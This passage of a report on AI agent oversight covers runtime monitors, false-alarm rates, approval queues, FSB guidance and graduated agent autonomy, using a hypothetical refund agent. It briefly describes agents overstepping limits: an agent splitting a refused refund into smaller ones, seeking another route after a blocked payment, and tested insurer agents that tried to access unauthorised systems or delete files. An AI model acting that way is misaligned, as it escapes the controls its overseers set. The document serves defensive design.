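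*Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies the idea to individual tool calls. It records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and blocks actions that do not fit the patterns in known legitimate runs. It would therefore stop a refund to a card number taken from a customer's email, even if nobody had written a rule about card numbers.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, are more concerned with slow change. An agent can keep within its permissions while its behaviour drifts because somebody has updated the model or because its customers have changed. Their design compares recent behaviour with a reference period using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

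D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the recent share of each kind of event and q is its usual share. About 10 percent of the retailer's refunds exceed $100. If that share rose to 20 percent, D would be 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044. If the share had not changed, D would be zero. The retailer would have to decide whether 0.044 deserves an alert, and could not tell from D alone whether the cause was fraud or a bad batch of winter coats. Fraud that was already common in the reference period would count as normal. Marín and Chaudhary have written the software but leave measuring its performance to later work.

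### Estimating where a run is heading

A monitor may be more useful if it can warn of trouble several steps ahead. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *ProbGuard* by estimating the probability that the rest of a run will stay safe. Their main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions: is the stove on, is the robot in the kitchen, has it been away too long? Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some as unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often the robot moves from one state to another in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 of those times the stove was on in the next state, so the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or 16.85 percent.

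A small collection of runs will not contain every move that could happen. To avoid treating unseen moves as impossible, ProbGuard can add one to the count of each move that the expert has not ruled out:

estimated probability = (times this move occurred + 1) / (times the robot left this state + number of possible moves)

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Standard software can use this model to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

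The same calculation can be applied to the refund agent, using illustrative figures. Suppose the agent has drafted a refund without opening the delivery record. In 80 percent of such runs, it opens the record next and finishes safely. In the other 20 percent, it goes straight to payment, and 30 percent of those payments are wrong. The chance of staying safe is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94 percent. If the agent then heads for payment, the chance drops to 70 percent. A monitor set to intervene when the chance falls below 90 percent would let the agent continue after the draft but intervene when it heads for payment, before any money has moved.

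When the estimate falls below the threshold, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it reconsider. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks. The robot ran on GPT-4o-mini, and they built the model of its behaviour from 30 runs per task.

| Response | Intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
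|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour, but the robot finished about one task in ten. The warning was a better compromise because it cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. A company could not accept 14 percent of runs being unsafe in a high-stakes use, but it might combine the warning with a hard limit.

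The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system without a language model, in a simulator. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. However, that figure comes from the 70 percent threshold, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 50 percent, it raised false alarms in three quarters of them. At 30 percent, it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than a second ahead, which would leave a driver little time to react.

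With answers computed in advance, the calculation took less than 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states. Choosing the right states is harder. If they leave out something important in the agent's history, the probabilities will be wrong, and more runs will not correct them. Even with good states, a formal guarantee of accuracy would have required between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and method, rather than the 30 used. The household robot also misbehaved often enough to learn from, but a small sample can miss rarer problems. If ten in every 5,000 of the retailer's refunds were harmful, a sample of 30 would have a 94 percent chance of containing none of them.

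### Why most alerts can be false

The refund agent makes 100,000 tool calls in 25 working days. Suppose 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alerts (0.95 × 10) and 999.9 false ones (0.01 × 99,990), about 1,009 in all. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are correct. An employee would have to check about 40 alerts a day to find a real problem every two or three days, and would probably stop reading them carefully.

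There is nothing wrong with this monitor. The harmless calls simply outnumber the harmful ones by 10,000 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of calls that are harmful, c the share of harmful calls that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless calls that it flags. Checking fewer calls can raise h. Most of the agent's calls only look something up, and 5,000 of the 100,000 issue refunds. Of these, 500 are for more than $100.

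| What the monitor checks | Harmful calls among them | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 tool calls | 10 | 9.5 | 999.9 | 0.9% |
| All 5,000 refunds | 10 | 9.5 | 49.9 | 16% |
| The 500 refunds above $100 | 10 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 66% |
| The 500 refunds above $100 | 4 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 43% |

The threshold cuts 1,009 alerts to about 14, but only if every harmful call is a large refund. In the last row, six of the ten harmful calls are something else, perhaps small refunds or an email with another customer's address. The monitor never checks these, so the retailer would miss more than half the harm. Restricting a monitor this way makes sense only if another control, such as a cap on small refunds, limits what the monitor doesn't check.

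Published tests can understate the share of alerts that would be false in real use, because they contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases were attacks or anomalies. They calculated that if only 2 percent of runs were hijacked, one of their own classifiers, with a respectable ranking score of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one. A language-model monitor released by Meta scored 0.930 on a benchmark it had not been trained on, but fewer than 10 percent of its alerts would be right at the same 2 percent rate. *StepShield* (2026) reports a language-model judge whose alerts would be right 60 percent of the time, assuming that 8.1 percent of runs go wrong. If only 2 percent went wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 26 percent of its alerts would be right. A buyer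 should therefore ask how often a monitor misses bad runs and how often it flags good ones, then calculate the share of correct alerts using its own estimate of how many runs go wrong.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Anthropic argues that in Claude Code a false alarm leads to one retry, because the agent usually finds another way. False alarms are a bigger problem for the refund agent. If the monitor blocked calls instead of raising alerts, and its errors were independent, about 18 percent of harmless refunds, or 36 customers a day, would have at least one of their 20 calls blocked. An agent can safely repeat a blocked lookup, but the retailer would not want it to respond to a blocked payment by looking for another way to send the money.

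### When the supervisor is wrong

Software that judges an agent can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee company in Singapore. They compared its built-in language-model judge with a thorough human review of test conversations. The judge caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another.

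The cause was partly bad design. The judge could mark conversations down for only three things: misunderstanding the customer's intent, the wrong tone for the brand, and poor personalisation. It had no category for a wrong basket or for an order placed without clear confirmation. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about such problems and filed 113 of them under tone. The judge's findings could not have stopped a release, because the pass-or-fail check did not use its scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not answer or broke a fixed test. The retailer could make the same mistake by buying a good judge and never connecting it to the payment tool.

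Other errors occurred because the judge assessed one reply at a time. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the basket, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To detect the danger, a judge must connect the allergy with the drinks already in the basket.

A supervisor may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model. The usual remedy is to use a different model, which helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If the agent's own model and the supervisor would each miss 5 percent of harmful refunds, both would miss only 0.25 percent if their errors were independent, but 5 percent if they failed on the same cases. The four models in the second *AgentTrust* paper had nearly equal accuracy, but that does not show whether they failed on the same actions. The paper has a more direct result on agreement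 between judges. Its system keeps past verdicts to guide later ones, and when it stored only verdicts that two judges agreed on, the share that were correct rose from 70 to 97 percent.

A second model can't catch a false claim if it has only the same false information as the agent it is judging. For example, if a customer falsely claims that a coat arrived torn, a judge that has only the email and the order will probably accept the claim. Adding a photograph or the courier's damage report might help more than using a better model.

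Another response is to use fixed rules alongside the judge. In auto mode, permission rules run before the model does. In the first version of *AgentTrust*, a language model gave a second opinion on every action that the rules had not already blocked. On an independent benchmark, this second opinion reduced missed attacks from 6.4 to 0.3 percent but raised false alarms from 2.1 to 4.8 percent. Marín and Chaudhary mention the problem of "governing the governor", in which each supervisor could need another to supervise it, without end. In their design, each check can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it. A faulty judge could then refuse a good refund, but it could not approve one that the $100 rule had held for an employee.

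The company also needs a record of the software judge's own work. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) recommends saving the exact model, instructions and settings behind each verdict, along with timeouts, invalid answers and how often people agree with the judge. A new judge would only advise until these records justify letting it block anything. The paper doesn't test this proposal.

Counting alerts is a poor way to find out how well a supervisor works. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of cases flagged and divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the retailer's 1,009 alerts, it gives about 10 harmful calls, which is the correct number. But if the monitor's true false-alarm rate were 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the same alerts would imply about 116 harmful calls. Random checks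 are slow. Even if the supervisor had missed all ten harmful refunds among 5,000, a sample of 100 would contain 0.2 of them on average. The retailer would learn more by giving the supervisor a few hundred refund cases that employees already know to be wrong, and repeating the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

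## Requiring a person to approve consequential actions

Some companies hold an agent's consequential actions until a person approves them, even when the rules allow the action and no monitor has raised an alert. At the retailer, the $140 refund for the torn coat would wait until an employee had looked at the claim and approved it.

One reason to require an employee's approval is that a software judge has only the inputs somebody has connected to it, while an employee who doubts the claim can ask for a photograph, ring the courier, or remember that a whole delivery of coats had weak seams last week. Nobody has to foresee these enquiries or write a rule for them. The employee can also refuse for a reason that no policy mentions, or decide that the policy is wrong in this case and pay anyway.

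A person can also answer for the result. If an auditor asks why the retailer paid a fraudster, the employee who approved the payment can explain the decision and face consequences for it. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the regulator's view that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models. The firm is therefore responsible whether or not anyone approved the payment, but a named approver lets it show who made the decision.

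There is some evidence that people can find what software misses. Human reviewers of the coffee company's ordering agent, for example, found many defects that the software judge missed. But the study by Zhang, Wang and Lei used the reviewers' findings as its standard of comparison, so it can't measure how many defects they overlooked.

### Approval and supervision

Human approval means an action does not take effect until a person agrees. Under human supervision, a person watches and can intervene, but the agent does not wait for approval. People in the industry often call these "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", respectively.

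The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists six forms of oversight in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This report adds the examples from the retailer.

| Form of oversight | What people do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | An employee approves all 200 refunds a day |
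| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | An employee takes over when a customer becomes frustrated |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from software | An employee checks the refunds that a monitor flags |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the agent has | A manager sets the $100 threshold |
| Kill switch | Halt the agent or restrict what it does | A manager stops all refunds |
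| Contestability | Hear appeals | A customer asks a person to reconsider a refusal |

The FSB thinks requiring approval for every decision may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. The retailer's $100 rule requires approval for only a tenth of refunds and relies on other controls for the rest. The draft allows such mixtures. It also suggests that firms define when to switch from one form of oversight to another, for instance when an agent's performance falls.

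Supervision may leave the person very little time to step in. An employee watching a screen would have to spot a bad refund before the payment system acts on it. Supervision works better against damage that builds up. If the agent had paid out twice the usual amount by noon, an employee could notice and stop it, although the morning's money would already be gone. Approval is more useful when the first mistake is expensive or impossible to reverse.

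A company can also hold each payment for half an hour and release it unless somebody objects. This is a form of supervision, though it looks like approval to the customer, because the payment goes out even if nobody has looked at the claim.

### Inside an approval queue

A request enters the queue when an action meets a condition called a trigger. The FSB's draft mentions high-risk actions, steps outside the scope people have set for the agent, and transactions above a certain value. The retailer might use the $100 threshold and add a second trigger for any refund to a card other than the one used for payment, since fraudsters can ask for small amounts too.

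Approval triggers based on money miss other kinds of harm, so actions such as deleting files need their own trigger. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

An agent can also trigger human review itself. The draft mentions systems that seek human feedback in particular situations or attach a confidence score to their output. These are useful additions, but a model misled by a customer's false story would probably rate the refund with high confidence and not trigger a review. The main triggers should therefore be in software the model doesn't control, such as a policy engine that refers certain calls to a person.

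What the employee sees matters as much as the trigger. A request that reads "Refund $140, item damaged. Approve?" contains only the agent's conclusion, and an employee with nothing else to go on can hardly disagree. A better request would show:

- the exact amount and the destination, including where the card number came from
- the customer's photograph and the courier's record
- earlier claims from the same address
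- the trigger that sent the refund to the queue
- whether the company could get the money back

It probably helps to put this evidence above the agent's summary, so that the employee forms a view before reading the agent's. The FSB's draft also recommends recording an agent's reasoning at each decision point, along with the data and tools it used. The record of tools is more reliable than the reasoning, which is still the agent's own account. An approval should cover only the exact call the employee approved. If the agent later changes the amount or the card number, the software should require a new approval.

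The retailer must then choose who may approve or refuse requests. According to the FSB's draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". An employee lacks the ability if they cannot open the courier's record, and the authority if they need a manager's permission to refuse. Paying reviewers by the number of requests they clear gives them an incentive to approve, because a refusal usually takes longer. The draft instead suggests performance measures that reward the quality of decisions. It also assigns the monitoring of an AI system in use to staff who did not help to build it.

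For larger sums, the draft mentions dual authorisation, in which two people must agree. Ideally, the second person decides without knowing the first person's decision. Otherwise, each may rely on the other to catch mistakes, and the second approval will add little protection.

When a reviewer refuses a refund, the software should close the case to the agent, which may otherwise try again by splitting the refund into smaller ones. It should then pass the customer to an employee, and the customer should have some way to appeal. The reviewer's reason is worth keeping. The FSB's draft recommends tracking when people override an AI system and using the patterns to improve both the system and the oversight. For example, if employees refused nearly every refund to a new card, the retailer could forbid such refunds, leaving fewer requests to review.

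When no reviewer answers a request to approve a payment, the safe default is to hold the money and pass the request to another reviewer after a fixed time. If unanswered requests were approved automatically, a fraudster could flood the queue with claims and wait for some to go through unread. However, holding payments means that honest customers wait whenever a reviewer is ill. Waiting for approval would also be the wrong default for an action where delay causes harm, such as freezing a stolen card.

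The strictest arrangement in the draft gives the agent no access to the payment system and has a person carry out the transaction. The agent would prepare the coat refund, and the employee would send it with their own credentials. This stops the agent from bypassing the queue, but it does not make the employee read the claim more carefully.

### How much a reviewer can handle

If an employee needs three minutes to check a refund, reviewing all 200 takes ten hours a day. Reviewing only the 20 above $100 takes one hour.

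One reviewer could not keep up with the full queue. If the refunds arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, 25 come in each hour. The employee can check only 20, so the backlog grows by five an hour and reaches 40 by closing time. To finish on time, the employee would have at most 2.4 minutes for each refund, with no breaks and no calls to the courier. With the threshold, a request arrives every 24 minutes on average, which leaves the employee plenty of time to check a doubtful one.

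The threshold lets the other 180 refunds a day, worth up to $18,000, go out without any human review. Whether this is a good bargain depends on where the harmful refunds are and on how much attention suffers in a long queue. Full review catches more of them than selective review only if:

catch rate in the full queue / catch rate in the short queue > share of harmful refunds that enter the short queue

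Suppose ten of the 5,000 refunds issued over 25 working days are harmful, and four of the ten are above $100. An employee who reviews only refunds above $100 and catches 80 percent of the harmful ones would stop 3.2 on average. An employee who reviews all 5,000 would stop more than that by catching over 32 percent of the harmful ones. Judged by the number of harmful refunds stopped, full review looks better even if the reviewer is tired and misses more of them.

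The comparison changes if the retailer counts money. If the four large refunds average $200 and the six small ones $50, the short queue contains $800 of the $1,100 at risk, or 73 percent. The employee would have to catch 58 percent in the full queue to save as much. Checking the small refunds would take nine extra hours a day, or 225 hours over the period, and would save at most $300.

These figures support using the threshold for refunds, but not for every kind of action. If the six smaller cases were emails that disclosed customers' addresses, the retailer could not so easily estimate the harm in money, and it might want to require approval for emails that contain personal data. The reviewers' workload also grows with the number of actions the agent takes. If the agent handled 400 refunds a day, reviewing all of them would take 20 hours, while reviewing only the short queue would take two.

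### How the FSB changed its advice

One of the main changes the FSB made to its guidance in 2026 also concerns which actions need a person. It published the draft on 10 June and invited comments until 22 July. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that AI agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight", because they might depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene. The newspaper also cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52 percent of respondents from the financial sector reported actively adopting agents. More than half of these (29 percent of the total) were still running pilots.

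The June draft's section on agents already listed steps that some financial institutions take, including requiring human approval for high-risk actions and for transactions above a certain value. Another listed step is adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The draft also says that AI in the loop may become necessary as firms adopt more AI systems, and that some monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI, although people and firms remain accountable. The Asian Banker's article *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treats this as the draft's main direction, but notes that the draft "draws a harder line where agents touch money".

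The FSB published the final version on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments it received, growing interest among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The commenters included banking groups, such as the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks, as well as the AI Standards Lab and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (FSB, 2026).

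One change is that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. In June, approval at checkpoints was only listed among the things that some institutions do. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, explains that each institution defines the specific conditions according to the risks of the use. The FSB therefore wants banks to have something like the retailer's $100 rule, but lets each bank choose the number.

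The final text also says that more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. The underlying principle is the same as in June, when the FSB tied oversight to a use's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. But the final text puts more emphasis on the riskiest uses, and a bank would now find it harder to argue that occasional checks are enough for them.

The FSB also dropped the phrase "synthetic employees" and instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or prompts.

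This correction seems sensible because controls designed for staff assume that a person understands roughly what the employer wants. A new clerk told to "keep customers happy" knows not to refund everybody, but an agent might not. Managers also expect a clerk who has worked well for a year to behave much the same next week, whereas the retailer's agent could behave differently as soon as somebody gave it a tool for issuing store credit. By the FSB's reasoning, that would be a good time to review the triggers.

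The practices remain voluntary, though the law firm Skadden, in its note on the draft, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected them to influence supervisors. The draft's section on human oversight describes what good oversight requires but gives no figures on how many of an agent's mistakes reviewers catch.

### How well people review

The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For agents, the most direct evidence here is Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and those who had already seen 50 or more requests refused it even less often than the rest.

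That is a very poor result for any company that asks people to approve an agent's every step. It is weaker evidence about a queue like the retailer's, because the testers were approving commands in the middle of other work, while the retailer's employee would have one job, 20 requests a day and a photograph to look at. The lower rate after 50 requests is consistent with repetition dulling attention, but the testers who had reached that point may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

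At the other extreme, the coffee company's reviewers examined conversations thoroughly. The two studies suggest that the conditions of review matter a lot, but the studies differ in too many ways, including the task and the kind of error, to show which condition matters most.

Critics of human approval think it becomes a formality wherever requests are frequent. If four of the retailer's 500 large refunds in 25 working days are harmful, an employee who approves everything without reading it is right 99.2 percent of the time. The four mistakes may come to light months later or never, while a refusal takes effort and may bring an immediate complaint from an honest customer. Even a diligent employee may therefore conclude that refusing is rarely worth it.

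Approval without proper review may be worse than no approval. Managers who believe that a person checks every large refund may raise the agent's limits or spend less on other controls. When something goes wrong, the named employee takes the blame for a decision they lacked the time or information to make properly. DIGIT also includes workforce deskilling among the risks that the FSB identifies. An employee who has spent two years only approving an agent's work may no longer recognise a suspicious claim.

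Defenders can accept nearly all of this criticism and still want a person to approve the actions that matter most. They propose sending people fewer requests, explaining them better and allowing enough time to refuse. A company that cannot do this shouldn't name anyone as the approver. The retailer's short queue fairly easily keeps requests few and leaves time to refuse, but the quality of the explanations depends on the design of the screen. This seems a reasonable answer to the critics, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, so the retailer should test it.

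### Planting errors

The FSB's draft suggests looking for cases in which staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping. In this queue, the approval rate would barely distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, since a perfect reviewer would approve 496 of the 500 large refunds and one who read nothing would approve all 500. The time spent on each request is a better clue, because nobody can examine a photograph and a delivery record in four seconds. But a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer examined them, as the reviewer may have been doing something else.

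A better test is to plant errors. The retailer would prepare deliberately wrong refund requests, disable their payment and mix them into the real queue. The share that the employee refuses is an estimate of the catch rate. One planted request a day would take 75 minutes to review over 25 days. If the employee caught 20 of the 25, the estimate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 61 and 91 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). With 80 caught out of 100, the range would narrow to between 71 and 87 percent.

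To test the defenders' answer, the retailer could randomly assign reviewers to check either every refund or only those above $100. Half of each group would see the evidence, and the other half only the agent's summary. The retailer would compare the share of planted errors caught, the share of valid refunds refused and the time customers waited. If reviewers who saw the evidence and checked only the larger refunds caught most of the errors, while the others missed them, the results would support both the critics' view of frequent approval and the defenders' remedy. If even the best group caught few errors, the retailer should rely more on caps and software and stop treating employee approval as a safeguard.

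The results would probably overstate somewhat how well reviewers normally perform. Only one large refund request in 125 is harmful, but planting one a day makes bad requests about seven times as common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully, which makes the measurement less accurate but benefits the retailer. The planted cases should include some that reviewers cannot detect from the evidence on the screen, such as a convincing photograph of someone else's torn coat. Employees will approve most of these however carefully they read, and the retailer will learn how much of its fraud no reviewer could have stopped.

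## Extending an agent's authority as its record grows

Each time an employee approves or refuses a refund, the retailer learns something about the agent. After a few thousand decisions, it knows roughly how often the agent was right when applying the retailer's own returns policy to its customers. On the fourth view, this record should determine how much the agent may do without an employee's approval.

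The alternative to extending an agent's authority gradually is to fix it at launch, when the company knows least about the agent. Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the finance software company Basware, argued against this in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* (December 2026), writing that "competence in a demo is not a track record in the process". A vendor chooses the cases in a demonstration, and nobody in the audience is trying to get money through a false claim. Benchmark scores have a similar limitation. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) warn that no score on *ADMITBench*, their test of the advice that language models give in industrial plants, amounts to permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

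The other three views also depend on facts from the agent's record. A manager who sets the refund limit at $100 rather than $150 is guessing unless somebody has counted the agent's mistakes between those amounts. The retailer also needs the record to estimate how many of a monitor's alerts will be false, and to decide which refunds most need an employee's review. Managers keep the caps, monitors and approvals, but tighten or loosen them according to the results.

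Companies treat new staff in much the same way, though the comparison is imperfect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that employers can tolerate staff using their discretion partly because they have professional obligations and can lose their jobs. Agents have no straightforward equivalent.

### From running unseen to acting alone

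Wilczek describes three levels of authority. An Advisor recommends, and a person decides. A Collaborator acts within agreed thresholds, and a person reviews the exceptions. An Operator works independently within limits the company has already tested. According to KMWorld's *Basware creates Governed Autonomy Framework for Finance*, the customer, not the vendor, sets the level separately for each process.

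Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by an industry group, starts one step lower, with a read-only "Intern". The names match only roughly, but the refund agent's progress under either scheme would look like this:

| Stage | What the refund agent does | Basware | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Receives a copy of each claim and records what it would do, while employees decide as before | – | Intern |
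| Recommending | Proposes a refund, which an employee approves or refuses | Advisor | Junior |
| Acting within thresholds | Pays refunds up to $100 and refers larger ones to an employee | Collaborator | Senior |
| Acting alone within tested limits | Also pays larger refunds, up to an amount at which the retailer has tested it | Operator | Principal |

Running the agent unseen is easy and nearly harmless, because it needs only permission to read. The retailer can compare 200 of the agent's decisions a day with its employees' decisions. A disagreement doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong, so somebody has to investigate, and the comparison misses any false claim that fools both the agent and the employee. The agent also never has to deal with the results of its own actions, such as a payment that fails halfway, so those problems can appear only at later stages.

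The refund agent is already at the third stage. The retailer will next decide whether to let it pay more than $100 without asking, and only its record on refunds is relevant to that decision. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level for each skill. If the retailer let an agent with an excellent record on refunds issue store credit, the agent would start at the lowest level for that skill.

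An organisation can also widen an agent's exposure without changing its autonomy. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) did this with coding assistants, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). GovTech tested for common failures and attacks before introducing Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and it added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on non-critical systems with lower levels of data access. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through MCP.

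During this phase, GovTech set up central logging, built a route from a sandbox to approved MCP servers, and had testers attack the new controls. The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, extends the assistants to developers at other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers get the MCP connections first, starting with the design program Figma. GovTech also loosened one control because constant approval requests were tiring the approvers. It now lets developers choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without asking.

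The case study reports no error rates and no standard that the assistants had to meet before the second phase. It is good evidence that a large organisation can widen access in steps and learn from each one, but not that GovTech based its decision to expand on a measured record.

### Moving up

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's criteria, an agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before moving up. People must accept more than 95 percent of its recommendations before it can leave the Junior level, and it needs accuracy above 99 percent to become a Principal. To be promoted, it must also pass a security review, show measurable value to the business, have no critical incidents at its current level and get approval from named people, including a risk committee for the top level.

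These percentages are too lenient for a busy agent. An agent that was right 99 percent of the time would still make 500 bad refunds a year. One that made ten harmful refunds in every 5,000 would be 99.8 percent accurate and would pass easily, unless the retailer counted one of them as a critical incident.

Weber and Taneja use the correction rate, which is the share of an agent's outputs that a person had to correct. They divide the outputs into batches of equal size and promote the agent on a skill only if:

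correction rate in the latest batch < correction rate three batches earlier

and the latest rate is also below a fixed limit. Where the company has a reliable automatic score for quality, enough outputs must pass that too, and a person must authorise the promotion. Read literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that had never needed correcting, because zero cannot fall. A low rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, as the two authors acknowledge. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, measured the quality of answers and did not test the promotion rules.

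The nearest thing to a tested example comes from Microsoft's cloud network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) is an engineer's account of his own team's system, in which agents diagnose and repair network faults. The agents move up through five levels of authority if they meet set thresholds for a minimum period. The measures include the success rate, the share of unnecessary repairs, and how often the software reverses a repair or an engineer overrules the agent. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90 percent of well-understood faults without a person, that fewer than 5 percent of its repairs are unnecessary, and that none of the unnecessary repairs affected customers.

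Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the number of faults, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the promotions were. The network also has an advantage over the retailer because its mistakes are easier to undo. He requires every action to be reversible, and the software saves a device's settings before changing them, so a mistake during a trial period does little harm. The retailer can't reliably reverse a payment or an email, so it has to learn from mistakes that it may never be able to undo.

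### Moving back down

Writing in TechRadar, Wilczek objects that very few deployment plans explain how an agent's authority will be reduced, though almost all explain how it will grow. She would judge an agent by its accuracy and by how much of its work others must redo. If these measures worsen, she would move an Operator back to Collaborator or Advisor, even if someone approved the Operator role six months earlier.

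In Weber and Taneja's design, software demotes the agent as soon as the correction rate passes a limit or the cases become too unlike those it has handled before, while promotion always needs a person. This makes sense because an unnecessary demotion wastes some employee time, whereas a late one can be expensive. Malik's system reduces authority by type of fault, so failures with one kind of device don't remove the agent's authority over the rest, but a general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice. Agentic Trust's *Perspective*, a summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, lists harsher rules. A critical incident sends an agent back to the Intern level, and three minor ones in an evaluation period lower it by one level.

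A retailer that adopts such rules must have people ready to take over, for up to ten hours a day if they have to review every refund. If no one is available, customers will wait, and a manager under pressure will probably restore the agent's old authority.

Promoting an agent can also remove the information that would justify demoting it later. Once refunds above $100 no longer need employees' approval, employees stop correcting them, so the correction rate falls to zero however badly the agent is doing. The retailer could keep checking two of the 20 large refunds each day, chosen at random. But if 1 percent of large refunds were bad, the sample would include a bad one only once every 50 working days on average. These checks would detect a sharp decline fairly soon but take a very long time to detect a slight one.

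A change in an agent's authority must also apply to work already under way. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that queues an order just before its limit falls. Software that treats the order as already approved will still execute it. In his design, each approval carries the version number of the agent's authority at the time, and the system that executes the order rejects it if that number is out of date. He tested this with a simulated broker. The retailer would need the same check for refunds waiting in its payment system.

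### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the agent has issued 3,000 refunds in 15 working days and nobody has found a bad one. If each refund has the same chance p of being bad, and the refunds are independent, the chance of n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with the record is the one at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

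n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns surgeons not to assume that an operation is safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

For the refund agent, 3/3,000 is 0.1 percent, or 50 bad refunds a year. The true number may well be lower, but the record cannot rule out 50. The record is still evidence against higher rates. If ten refunds in every 5,000 were bad and the retailer noticed them all, the chance of a clean run of 3,000 would be only about 0.25 percent.

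The retailer will not notice every bad refund. If its checks catch 60 percent of them, a refund produces a visible failure with probability 0.6p, and the bound on p rises to 3/(0.6 × n). This is about 0.17 percent, or 83 bad refunds a year.

| Clean refunds | Working days | Bad refunds a year not ruled out, if checks notice all | If checks notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 15 | 50 | 83 |
| 30,000 | 150 | 5 | 8 |
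| 150,000 | 750 | 1 | 1.7 |

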